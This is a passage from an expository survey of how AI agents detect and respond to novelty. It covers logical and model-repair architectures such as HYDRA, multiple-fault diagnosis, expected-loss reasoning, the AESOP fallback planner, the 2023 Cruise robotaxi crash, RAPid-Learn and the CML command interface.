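The agent missed most of the moved properties but won more games than before. This is probably because it receives many current values directly from the game and uses them whether or not it has noticed a change. New classes were harder to exploit, because a formula based on rents and landing probabilities can include a new rent but cannot represent an unknown kind of action.

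In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) use logic to detect new actions. Their Monopoly agent derives an expected board from its knowledge of the rules and compares it with the actual one. It treats an action as a novelty if the action isn't on its list, or if a listed action fails although its preconditions hold or works although they don't. If the board differs from the expected one and nobody has acted, the agent reports a changed relation.

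An example from Thai and colleagues shows why the timing of the comparison matters. Under a new rule, a player must build evenly on all properties of a colour in the same move, or the game removes the new house at the end. An agent that compares boards right after building will see nothing wrong. An agent that compares them after the house disappears can report a changed relation, but it will look for the fault in the wrong rule if it attributes the missing house to its building action. Thai and colleagues report high detection and adaptation rates in third-party tests.

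### The Tufts architecture

Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues at Tufts University developed a more general version of this logical approach in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (2021). Their agent stores facts and rules in a knowledge base KB. If a new observation σ contradicts KB, the agent looks for the smallest set of beliefs Φ such that (KB − Φ) ∪ σ contains no contradiction, then drops those beliefs.

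There may be several smallest sets of beliefs that an agent could drop to remove a contradiction. Suppose a robot believes that unlocked doors open when pushed, that the staff door is unlocked, and that it has just pushed the door. The door stays shut. Dropping any one of the three beliefs removes the contradiction, so the robot can't tell by logic alone whether the hinge is stuck, the door is locked, or its arm missed.

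Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues add a search for repairs that depends on how the plan failed (*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*). As in NovelCraft, their agent has to build a pogo stick, and it shares the simulated world with traders and a rival.

| Failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent finds no plan, for example because the crafting table is missing | It explores: it may open the safe, visit other rooms or approach other actors |
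| An action's preconditions turn out not to hold | It corrects its record of the current state and plans again |
| An action has only some of its expected effects | It records the new effects and plans again |
| An action has none of its expected effects | It looks for an unknown precondition, tries other known actions for unknown effects, and learns a new way to carry out the action by reinforcement learning |

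The remedies in the last row usually require more resources from left to right, although designers can change the order. To avoid wasting time, the agent explores a novelty only briefly unless the novelty prevents it from completing the task.

The architecture also detects changes in how other actors behave. For each type of actor, a neural network learns how probable each action is in a given situation, and the agent flags actions that are very improbable for that type. The agent also counts each observed action as a vote for the type most likely to have taken it. In a hypothetical example, eight of a trader's last ten actions are more typical of a rival who collects wood. The agent can then report that the trader is behaving like a rival, which is more useful than reporting only that the trader is unusual.

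Goel and colleagues report that their agents completed tasks efficiently despite novelties that a separate team had concealed from the developers. However, the simulated world gave the agent an easier start than a real lobby would, because it supplied object descriptions and the actions of others in symbolic form. A separate image detector could flag an unfamiliar picture but not identify what was unfamiliar about it, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such novelties are difficult to accommodate. They also say that the agent can combine its existing concepts in new ways but cannot invent a new kind of representation.

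### HYDRA: repairing the numbers in a physical model

Unlike a door, which is either open or shut, a robot's position can be slightly wrong, so an agent in a physical world also has to decide how much error matters. Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) introduced HYDRA for such cases, and *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes it in more detail. HYDRA plans with an explicit model that lists the agent's actions separately from events, such as a collision, and continuous processes, such as a bird's flight. It can therefore change the value for gravity without changing the rule for collisions.

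HYDRA has monitors for three kinds of surprise: unknown objects, unexpected rewards, and differences between the predicted and observed course of a plan. For the last of these, it simulates plan π with its model D and compares each predicted state S(π, D)[i] with the corresponding state S(τ)[i] in the observed trajectory τ. The inconsistency score is

C(π, D, τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ_i γ^i ‖S(τ)[i] − S(π, D)[i]‖

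The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later states less weight, because small errors accumulate even in a familiar world. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair. Each basic repair changes the model slightly, for example by adding a fixed amount to one of its numbers. HYDRA simulates the plan again with each repaired model, combines repairs where necessary, and stops when C falls below the threshold.

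In a made-up example, the robot's speed in the model is 1 metre per second, but the robot moves only 0.8 metres each second for three seconds. The errors in its predicted position are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, and with γ = 0.9 the score averaged over these three states is 0.31. HYDRA may lower either the speed or the assumed starting point in steps of 0.1.

| Repair | Errors in metres | Score |
|---|---|---|
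| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Starting point lowered once | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Speed lowered once | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Speed lowered twice | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Any sensible threshold selects the last repair. With ordinary replanning, the robot would only have driven a little farther, and it would have made the same wrong prediction on the next trip. As Mohan and colleagues point out, replanning assumes the model is basically right.

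Designers set the threshold by hand for each environment. It is 0.009 for a version of CartPole, where the model is accurate, and 10 for Science Birds, a version of the game Angry Birds with much messier physics. The Science Birds score is 50 points for every pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height; it doesn't use distances between whole states. One wrong prediction about a pig is enough to exceed the threshold, but HYDRA reacts only if the score stays high for more than three consecutive games.

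Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts quickly to certain types of novelty, and people can inspect its repairs because each one is an explicit change to the model. But a repair can still rest on the wrong diagnosis, and HYDRA can change only the numbers its designers chose. If the model has no number for wind, the search may adjust gravity instead, and the repaired model will fail when the bird flies in the other direction.

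Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of modelling done by hand. According to *NovelGym* (2024), WorldCloner learns a symbolic model of the familiar world and uses it to detect changes. Recent work, such as *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), examines repairs made entirely by language models. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies adaptation in agents that work in a computer terminal.

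### Why two changes are harder than one

HYDRA can combine repairs, but Mohan and colleagues tested it with at most one novelty per trial. The Monopoly tests had the same limit. Mohan and colleagues argue that if faults occur independently, two at once are much rarer than one and far harder to identify. If 20 changes are possible and each independently has a 1% chance of occurring, exactly one occurs 16.5% of the time and exactly two occur 1.6% of the time. But if each has a 10% chance, two changes are slightly more likely than one (28.5% against 27.0%).

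The assumption that changes are independent is also doubtful when an agent enters new surroundings. Langley's underwater vehicle met kelp, currents and corrosive water because it had moved to a new region, so one change made the others more likely.

Identifying what has changed is harder when several changes may have occurred together. With 20 possible changes, an agent that allows for only one has 20 explanations to consider. If it allows for several, it must also consider 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and larger sets, which makes more than a million combinations in all. An agent that tests them one by one will run out of time, so it needs a way to rule out many combinations at once.

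### Conflicts and minimal explanations

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, found such a way for electronic circuits. (Johan de Kleer later worked on HYDRA as well.) In the same year, Reiter, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, put forward a general theory of the problem. Both start from a model of how a system should behave and ask which parts must be abnormal to explain what it actually does.

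The standard example has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier computes 2 × 3 = 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. The observed outputs are 10 from A1 and 12 from A2.

A conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be working. If A1, M1 and M2 all worked, the first output would be 12, but it is 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict. The second conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, is less obvious because the second output is correct. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have produced 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, the second output should be 4 + 6 = 10, but it is 12.

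Every explanation has to include at least one part from each conflict. De Kleer and Williams keep only the minimal explanations, those from which no part can be removed:

- A1 is faulty.
- M1 is faulty.
- A2 and M2 are both faulty.
- M2 and M3 are both faulty.

M2 cannot be the only faulty part, because it is not in the second conflict. In the last two cases, a second fault hides the effect of M2 on the second output. The five parts allow 32 combinations of working and faulty, and 27 still fit the measurements, but these four minimal explanations represent them all. The diagnosis requires only a model of how each part behaves when it works, and doing without a list of the ways a part can fail is an advantage in an open world.

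The next step is to choose a measurement. De Kleer and Williams give each explanation C_i a probability p_i and measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i. The best measurement is the one that leaves the lowest expected entropy. If every part rarely fails, nearly all the probability lies with two explanations: A1 alone is at fault, or M1 alone is. M2 should output 6 in both cases, so measuring it would hardly help. Measuring M1 would help more, because its output should be 6 if A1 is at fault and 4 if M1 is.

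| Measured output of M1 | Minimal explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| 4 | M1 |
| 6 | A1; A2 and M2; M2 and M3 |
| Any other value | A1 and M1; A2, M1 and M2; M1, M2 and M3 |

The method looks only one measurement ahead, because evaluating every possible sequence would take too long.

De Kleer and Williams point out that the same reasoning works for theories. An engineer repairing a circuit assumes the model is right and looks for faulty parts, while a scientist looks for errors in the model itself. An open-world agent is in the scientist's position. In a constructed example, the robot arrives late at the desk, so its assumptions about the lobby floor, its motor and its map cannot all be right. It then arrives late at the lifts, so its assumptions about the carpet, its motor and the lift timetable cannot all be right either. A change in the motor alone would explain both delays. Otherwise,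 the explanation needs one change in the floor or the map and another in the carpet or the timetable, which gives four possible pairs.

Other aspects of the method carry over less easily. De Kleer and Williams assume that measurements don't affect the circuit, that its behaviour doesn't change over time, that parts fail independently and that all measurements take the same effort. A robot that tests a floor by driving across it may skid into a guest, and the floor may dry before the second test.

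### Changes that hide each other

Some explanations of the circuit's behaviour include two faulty parts that contribute to its second output, even though that output was correct. Engineers call this effect masking, and it can hide a pair of changes completely. De Kleer and Williams therefore do not treat a correct prediction as proof that the parts involved work.

In a hypothetical example, a waxed floor cuts each of a robot's steps to 0.8 of its normal length, and a new motor multiplies each step by 1.25. The two changes cancel out, so the robot still moves 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 metre per command. Its distance predictions stay correct, so neither HYDRA's inconsistency score nor a cumulative-sum test on the same distances would raise an alarm.

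| Test | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|
| Waxed floor, new motor | 1 m | 1 m |
| Carpet, new motor | 1 m | 1.25 m |
| Waxed floor, old motor | 1 m | 0.8 m |

The two changes become noticeable when the robot drives onto the carpet, which may happen at the worst moment. Refitting the old motor would remove one of the changes but make the robot perform worse on the waxed floor, so an agent that judged each repair only by whether performance improved would put the new motor back.

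Partial masking is more deceptive. If the motor factor is 1.3 and the floor factor is 0.8, the robot moves 1.04 metres per command, which looks like one harmless change of 4%. More driving on the same floor would not reveal the two changes, because the distance moved depends only on the product of the factors. The robot needs a measurement that depends on them differently, such as a count of wheel turns. The wheels would turn far enough to cover 1.3 metres while the robot moved 1.04, and dividing 1.04 by 1.3 gives the floor factor of 0.8.

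### One cause or two

When two things go wrong together, they may have a single cause or separate ones. To compare these explanations, an agent can multiply the prior probability of each by the probability of what happened if that explanation were true. The explanation with the larger product is more probable.

In a made-up example, the robot's steps become short and its camera pictures become dark. One possible cause is a failing power supply, which has a prior probability of 0.001 and produces both symptoms 30% of the time. Alternatively, the floor could be waxed and the lamps dim. These two causes are independent, each has a prior probability of 0.02, and each always produces its symptom.

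| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of both symptoms | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing power supply | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 43% |
| Waxed floor and dim lamps | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0004 | 57% |

If these are the only explanations, two causes are more likely than one. The single cause has a higher prior probability, but it makes the observed symptoms less likely. The result is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If the floor and lamp problems each had a prior of 0.01, the probability of two causes would fall to 25%. If instead the lamps were dim 20% of the time when the floor was waxed, perhaps because the cleaners work at night, the probability would rise to 93%.

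With the original numbers, neither explanation is likely enough to justify ignoring the other. A voltage reading would help distinguish them. If a healthy supply always gives a normal reading and a failing one gives one 20% of the time, a normal reading raises the probability of two causes from 57% to 87%.

### When changing one thing at a time is enough

Changing only the floor was enough to separate its effect from the motor's, because on the carpet the waxed floor's effect disappeared and the motor's remained. In general, this method works if the agent can remove or measure each change separately, the other changes stay constant during the test, and each change has the same effect whether or not the others are present. The robot's case meets the last condition when effects are expressed as multipliers, since the waxed floor shortens each step by 20% with either motor.

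Testing one change at a time can fail when changes interact. Suppose the robot skids only when it pushes a heavy suitcase on a wet floor. If it starts from normal conditions, it tests the wet floor without the suitcase, then the suitcase on a dry floor. It doesn't skid in either test, so it wrongly concludes that neither change matters. If it starts from the skid instead, removing either change stops the problem, so the robot will attribute the skid to whichever change it removed first.

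The opposite problem arises when either change alone is enough to cause the failure. Suppose an automatic door stays shut because it is locked and its motor is broken. Unlocking the door does not open it, and neither does replacing the motor if someone has locked the door again. The robot has to keep the first repair in place while it tries the second.

Testing all combinations solves both problems, but while two possible changes require four tests, ten require 1,024. An agent should therefore first use conflicts to narrow the list, then test combinations of only the changes that remain. Even then, it may have to act before the diagnosis is complete, and it must decide separately in what order to deal with the changes.

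## Choosing a response to one novelty

SOLA pairs each characterisation of a novelty with a response, but the pairing does not determine how accurate the characterisation must be before the agent acts on it. The required accuracy depends on whether the novelty matters to the performance task and how much harm each response would do if the characterisation were wrong.

### Whether the novelty matters

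Liu and colleagues want a self-driving car to attend to novel objects that are on the road ahead or might end up there, and to ignore those in the shops along the street. More generally, a novelty is irrelevant if the agent should do the same thing whatever it turns out to be. An unfamiliar object in a shop may be a lamp or a sculpture, but the car should drive on either way.

A novelty's relevance can change quickly. For example, an unfamiliar animal behind a garden fence is irrelevant to a passing car until the animal reaches an open gate. The agent therefore has to keep checking whether the novelty is relevant for as long as it is nearby.

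### The available responses

An agent has about seven kinds of response to a relevant or possibly relevant novelty.

| Response | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | The best action is the same whatever the novelty is | The novelty becomes relevant later |
| Use the default response | The agent cannot characterise the novelty in time | The default is unsafe in this situation |
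| Look closer | More evidence could change the choice | Better options disappear in the meantime |
| Ask a person | Someone knows more and can answer in time | The person is wrong or misunderstands the question |
| Copy another agent | A similar agent has just dealt with the same thing | The two agents differ in a way that matters |
| Replan | The agent's model still fits the situation | The model is wrong, so the new plan fails too |
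| Explore by trial | Mistakes are cheap and reversible | A mistake does lasting damage |

Liu and colleagues illustrate asking and copying with a car that encounters a black patch on the road. The car can ask its passenger what the patch is. If the passenger says it is tar and the car knows nothing about tar, the car can ask what to do, follow the instruction and remember it. It can also watch the car in front and do the same if that car crosses safely. But a lorry can pass over a plank that would damage a low car, so the agent should check that it resembles whatever it copies.

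Exploring by trial and error is the riskiest option. Liu and colleagues consider it extremely challenging in real environments, where the agent cannot undo its actions. The agent also needs its own way to judge which outcomes are good and which actions are safe.

### Weighing the losses: an unknown object on the road

Designers can compare responses by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. In a constructed example, a car approaches an unknown object that is either harmless, like a plastic bag, or solid, like a concrete block. The table shows the loss from each response in arbitrary units, and p is the probability that the object is solid.

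| Response | Loss if harmless | Loss if solid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Slow down | 1 | 20 | 1 + 19p |
| Stop | 6 | 5 | 6 − p |

Stopping avoids the object but carries some risk of being hit from behind. This risk is slightly lower when the drivers behind can see a reason to stop.

Continuing and slowing down have the same expected loss when 100p = 1 + 19p, which gives p = 1/81, or about 1.2%. Slowing down and stopping have the same expected loss when 1 + 19p = 6 − p, which gives p = 25%. The car should therefore continue below 1.2%, slow down between 1.2% and 25%, and stop above 25%. Its description of the object only has to be precise enough to show which of these three ranges p falls in. If the car thinks the object is probably a bag but has a 20% chance of being solid, it should slow down, with an expected loss of 4.8 compared with 20 for continuing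 and 5.8 for stopping. It should also slow down if the chance is 5%, so it doesn't need to find out which figure is right.

Some errors in p are much worse than others. If the car estimates 20% and the true figure is 30%, it slows down at an expected loss of 6.7, when stopping would have reduced that to 5.7. If it estimates 0.1% and the true figure is 20%, as could happen with the cement sack that looks like a plastic bag, it drives on at an expected loss of 20, when slowing down would have reduced that to 4.8.

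The bands also depend on losses that the designers have to assume. If hitting a solid object were ten times worse at either speed, the car should slow down when p is between about 0.12% and 2.5% and stop when p is higher. A novelty score or a conformal p-value cannot replace p, the probability that the object is solid, because it measures how unusual the object looks.

An agent can estimate some risks from experience. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a single slip on a shiny black surface, a car may overestimate the danger and slow down whenever it sees a similar surface. Given the losses above, slowing down may be reasonable. Suppose that a slip is as bad as hitting a solid object, and that after s slips in n crossings the car estimates the probability of slipping on the next crossing as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 80 safe crossings the estimate is 1/82, just low enough for the car to continue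 at full speed. A slip on the next crossing raises it to 2/83, or 2.4%, and the car then needs another 80 safe crossings before it should return to full speed.

### Looking closer while other options remain

Suppose that at p = 20% the car could find out for certain what the object was. It would stop if the object was solid and continue if it was harmless, so its expected loss would be 0.2 × 5 = 1. Slowing down without looking has an expected loss of 4.8, so the information is worth up to 3.8. But if the car gets the answer too late to stop and can only slow down, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the information is worth only 0.8. An agent should therefore keep its other options open while it looks closer.

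*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a robot controller built on this idea. A fast detector flags anomalies, and a slower language model assesses whether they are dangerous.

1. The detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding and compares it with embeddings from the robot's normal operation. It can do this 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.
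2. If the scene is unfamiliar, the robot begins a manoeuvre that keeps its fallback plans possible. Meanwhile, the language model reasons about the anomaly.
3. The language model either lets the robot carry on with its task or chooses one of the fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

The planner has to ensure that the fallbacks are still possible when the language model answers. At every time step t it computes a normal plan and a recovery plan for each fallback i. With x as the robot's state, u as its control inputs and X_i as the safe region for fallback i, the recovery plans must satisfy

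x^i_(t+T+1) ∈ X_i for every fallback i

u^i = u^j for the first K steps, for every pair of fallbacks i and j

T is the planning horizon and K is the longest time the language model may take. All the recovery plans begin with the same K actions, so the robot can carry these out before it knows which fallback it will need. The normal plan shares only its first action with the recovery plans, which lets the robot make progress on its task without taking a step that would leave it with no fallback.

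Sinha and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in 500 scenarios, with T set to 4 seconds and K to 1.5 seconds. With AESOP, the drone always reached the landing region the language model chose. A planner that maintained fallbacks but did not account for the language model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that looked for a recovery plan only after identifying a danger succeeded 15% of the time.

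The 100% figure does not show that the language model chose correctly. In a separate test on written descriptions of anomalies met by an air taxi, GPT-4 caught 65% of the dangerous ones when it answered immediately and 89% when it reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it also called 10% of the harmless anomalies dangerous. In a timing test, step-by-step reasoning took GPT-4 an average of 18.9 seconds, far longer than the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation. The simulated drone, which averaged about 2.5 metres per second, would have flown about 47 metres in that time. Newer models are probably more accurate, but AESOP's guarantee still holds only if the language model never takes longer than K.

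False alarms are also a problem, because the robot usually slows down after each one. In the text-based tests, Sinha and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that about 5% of normal observations would exceed it. At 20 observations a second, this would average one false alarm per second, though they would tend to cluster.

The proof guarantees that at least one fallback will always be possible, but not that all of them will. It also assumes that the regions designated as safe are actually safe. If a concert is taking place in the field, the drone can land on the audience while satisfying every constraint in the planner.

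### A default response that did harm: the Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

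Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Exponent's analysis also has long redactions, so the public account of the software is incomplete.

According to Exponent, the software should have made an emergency stop. Instead, it started a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane, because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its estimate of the pedestrian's position was inaccurate, and it did not track her at all after the impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not register the position as a place to stop.

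Inconsistent classification contributed to the Uber crash of 2018, but Exponent found that it did not affect how Cruise's software responded after a separate collision with a pedestrian, because the software was designed to treat any non-vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The important error was that the software got the pedestrian's location wrong.

Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. Leaving a traffic lane usually makes a stopped car safer, but it is a terrible response when someone may be underneath. Suppose staying in the lane has a loss of 2, while pulling over has a loss of 0 if nobody is under the car and 1,000 if somebody is. Pulling over is then better only if the probability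 that somebody is there is below 0.2%. The probability is surely much higher when a car has just hit something and lost track of a nearby pedestrian.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote operators before it moved again. The operators connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It stopped only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

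SOLA's rule about defaults would not have prevented this, because Cruise's software had a characterisation and acted on it. A safer rule would also cover conflicting evidence, such as a pedestrian who disappears from tracking just before an impact. Even then, the agent would have to check whether its default was safe in the current situation, since staying still is usually right with a person under the car, but not on a railway crossing.

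Cruise's software had also judged relevance too narrowly before the crash. About two seconds before the other car hit the pedestrian, the software predicted paths for the car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. But it considered only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software sent the brake command only 0.25 seconds before that impact.

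Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed stationary. The company has since stopped operating.

### Learning a way past an obstacle: RAPid-Learn

A default response can keep an agent out of trouble but may leave the task unfinished. If none of the agent's known actions will get it past an obstacle, it may have to learn a new action by trial and error. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) tested a way to limit how much the agent has to learn.

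The agent begins with a symbolic plan for the familiar pogo-stick task, here set in a small grid world. When an action fails, it keeps the rest of the plan and uses reinforcement learning to find a way past the failure. It succeeds if it reaches a state where the failed action's intended effects hold, or from which it can resume the plan at a later step. It then stores what it has learned as a skill and reuses that skill whenever the same action fails.

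The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching such a state, but loses 350 instead if it has made the goal impossible along the way, for example by using up materials. It loses 1 for every other step, which encourages short solutions.

The agent also uses its existing knowledge to decide what to try. It sometimes starts by walking to a new object, and tends to favour new actions and the action that failed. One version adds c√(ln t / N(a)) to the selection score of each favoured action and subtracts the same amount from the others. Here t is the number of steps so far, N(a) is how often the agent has tried action a, and c sets the strength of the preference. The bonus is largest for favoured actions the agent has rarely tried.

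The table compares this version with the faster of two methods that adapt a policy learned before the change. Each cell gives the average number of steps needed to adapt, then the success rate afterwards.

| Change | RAPid-Learn | Adapting an old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trees break only if the agent holds an axe, which it must find | 2,350 / 95% | 98,000 / 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 / 98% | 167,000 / 90% |
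| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, with a tap placed in front of it | 28,500 / 95% | Did not converge |
| The agent must scrape planks from trees instead of breaking them for logs | 6,820 / 86% | 68,600 / 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 42 times faster in the three cases where both comparison methods worked. The advantage of two orders of magnitude that Goel and colleagues describe fits only some of the comparisons with the slower method. Their claim that RAPid-Learn consistently outperforms both methods is true of speed but not of success rates. In the plank task, two of its three versions succeeded less often than either method, at 86% and 87% compared with 93% and 94%. The third version, which explored without favouring any actions, reached 96%, so favouring certain actions may have been unhelpful there.

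The rubber tree took longest partly because the agent had to learn twice. After it learned to extract rubber, its next planned action failed because the new tree could not be broken. In another test, the agent handled two independent changes by learning a separate skill for each.

These results are good evidence that keeping the working part of a plan saves a lot of learning, but much weaker evidence that a robot could learn this way while doing its job. At one action per second, 2,350 steps would take 39 minutes and 28,500 would take nearly eight hours. The agent could also start again after an irreversible mistake, which a robot could not do after breaking a vase. RAPid-Learn handles only novelties that make a plan fail, and it assumes that the goal stays the same and that some plan for reaching it exists.

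### Looking things up and using tools

Agents built on language models have further options, such as searching for information or running a calculation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that large general-purpose models cannot handle every unfamiliar input by adjusting themselves. Some facts, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document, may appear in neither the model nor the data available for updating it. No adjustment can supply these facts, but an agent can look them up.

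They express the argument with two sets. R(Θ) contains the inputs that the model could handle after any practical adjustment, and R_ext contains those that it could handle through some sequence of searches, tool calls or requests for help. An agent with both can reach

R_agent = R(Θ) ∪ R_ext

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this set is, by definition, at least as large as R(Θ). The important question is how much the external resources add to it.

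One proposed agent diagnoses why an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response, acts and checks the result, trying again if the check fails. For example, it should run a search to answer a question about yesterday's events and use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication. If it has no reliable way to answer, it should abstain or refer the question to a person.

The argument is convincing for missing facts and exact calculations, but it shows only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, and the agent still has to find it. In a constructed example, the greeting robot can look up David in the hotel's booking system, but it has no reason to do so if it mistakes him for John.

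This also weakens their answer to the objection that such agents are too slow. They propose running the full process only when the agent detects an unfamiliar input, so familiar inputs cause little delay. But if the agent misclassifies an unfamiliar input as familiar, it runs neither the search nor the check. Wang and colleagues themselves regard confident, unnoticed errors as a central danger of these models.

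Advocates of tool use concede that tools introduce new ways to fail, since a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over several steps, but argue that these failures are easier to observe because people can inspect a document or a tool's output. This is an advantage if someone does so before the agent acts. Cruise's remote operators had live video from the robotaxi, but it was already moving when they connected. An agent should therefore try actions that only gather information before those that change the world, and require stronger evidence for any action it cannot undo.

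Wang and colleagues report no new experiments. They cite gains from retrieval, tools and self-checking, but acknowledge that many of the systems that achieved these gains lack part of the process the paper proposes. They also argue that correctness matters more than speed in medicine, finance, law and science. That may often be true, but a car approaching an unknown object can wait for a search to finish only if it has first slowed down enough to be able to stop in time.

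## Unfamiliar commands: working out what was meant

An instruction can be as unfamiliar as an object, and a car that asks its passenger about a black patch on the road still has to understand the answer. A guest who tells the greeting robot to "kill the lights" is using new words for something it may already know how to do. Another guest may ask it to mend a watch, which it can't do, and a third may ask it to take a suitcase "to the room" without saying which room. The robot should learn the phrase, decline to mend the watch and ask which room the guest means, so it has to identify the kind of problem before it responds.

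### Matching words to actions: CML

*Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes CML (Command Matching and Learning), the text interface that grew into an example of SOLA. CML is designed for programs with a fixed list of actions. One test program is a grid of coloured blocks with seven actions, such as adding, moving and removing blocks. CML handles a command in six steps.

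1. Seed commands. For each action, a developer writes one or more example commands with variables in place of the details. For instance, in "move X1 to X2", X1 is a set of blocks and X2 a location.
2. Tagging and rephrasing. A user types "relocate the blue block to the left of D". CML labels "blue" as a colour, "left" as a direction and "D" as a name. It also replaces "relocate" with the synonym "move", which appears in a seed command.
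3. Reduction. No action takes a colour, a direction and a name, so CML calls helper functions. One finds the blue block, another finds block D, and a third turns "left of D" into a location. The command now has the form "move these blocks to this location".
4. Matching. CML considers only the seed commands with the same types of variable as the reduced command, and picks the one with the most similar wording.
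5. Checking. CML asks whether it understood correctly and treats silence as a yes. If the user says no, it lists the possible actions in plain English, best match first. The user picks one and confirms the details, or rephrases the command and gets a new list.
6. Storing. The user's phrase, with variables in place of the details, becomes another seed command for the chosen action.

The reduction step must leave some details unchanged. In "colour block A red", red is the colour the block should become, so a helper that replaced "red" with the set of red blocks would lose the command's meaning. CML finds such cases automatically by comparing the variable types that the actions and helpers take.

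One of the similarity measures that Mazumder and colleagues tried is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of words two phrases share by the number of different words they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The table applies it to three constructed commands, using two seed commands from Liu and colleagues, who later described CML again using household lights as the example. X1 stands for the kitchen.

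| Command | "Switch on the light in X1" | "Switch off the light in X1" |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the light in the kitchen | 4/8 = 0.50 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Kill the light in the kitchen | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Don't switch on the light in the kitchen | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

The index matches "turn off" correctly. "Kill" produces a tie, so the system has to ask, but once the user has picked "switch off", "kill" will match exactly next time. "Don't switch on" gets the highest score in the table, but the match is the opposite of what the user wants, so a high score doesn't make it safe to skip the check.

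Users can also teach the system something false. In *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, Liu and Mazumder (2020) suggest holding each new phrase in a buffer until several other users have confirmed it. They also suggest learning from demonstration. If a command fails and the user then turns off a lamp by remote control, the system can record that action as the command's meaning.

### Tests with 519 commands

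Mazumder and colleagues tested CML on the blocks and on a program for designing web pages. Five graduate students who did not know how CML worked wrote the commands, including some that the programs could not carry out, and then judged CML's interpretations. The accuracy figures below are for the version that uses the Jaccard index, except in the last row, which is for a version that gives rarer words more weight and was tested without learning.

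| | Blocks | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 313 | 206 |
| Correct without learning | 212 (67.7%) | 166 (80.6%) |
| Correct with learning | 215 (68.7%) | 173 (84.0%) |
| Impossible commands recognised as impossible | 14 of 42 (33%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Learning added only three correct commands for the blocks and seven for the web pages. If gains and losses were equally likely, and learning spoilt no command that had been correct before, three gains would happen by chance one time in eight and seven gains one time in 128. The improvement for web pages is therefore probably real, but the one for blocks may not be. Mazumder and colleagues point out that few of the test commands resembled the newly learned ones. They expect larger gains when many users repeat the same phrases, which is plausible, though the test does not show it.

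The test is better evidence about the other parts of CML. Without the helper functions, accuracy fell to 16% for blocks and 13% for web pages, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Without rephrasing, it fell to 59% and 68%.

The figures for impossible commands are very uncertain. Even if the 14 impossible web-page commands were a random sample, 10 successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 45% and 88%. Commands from five students at one university are also less varied than those of the public.

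Impossible commands are dangerous because CML can mistake them for different commands. It interpreted "move the green block to first row" as a command to remove the block. "First row" is not a coordinate, so CML could extract only a set of blocks. Removal was the only candidate because it is the only action that takes just a set of blocks, and the published algorithm has no minimum score that would have rejected it.

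### Requests that match no known action

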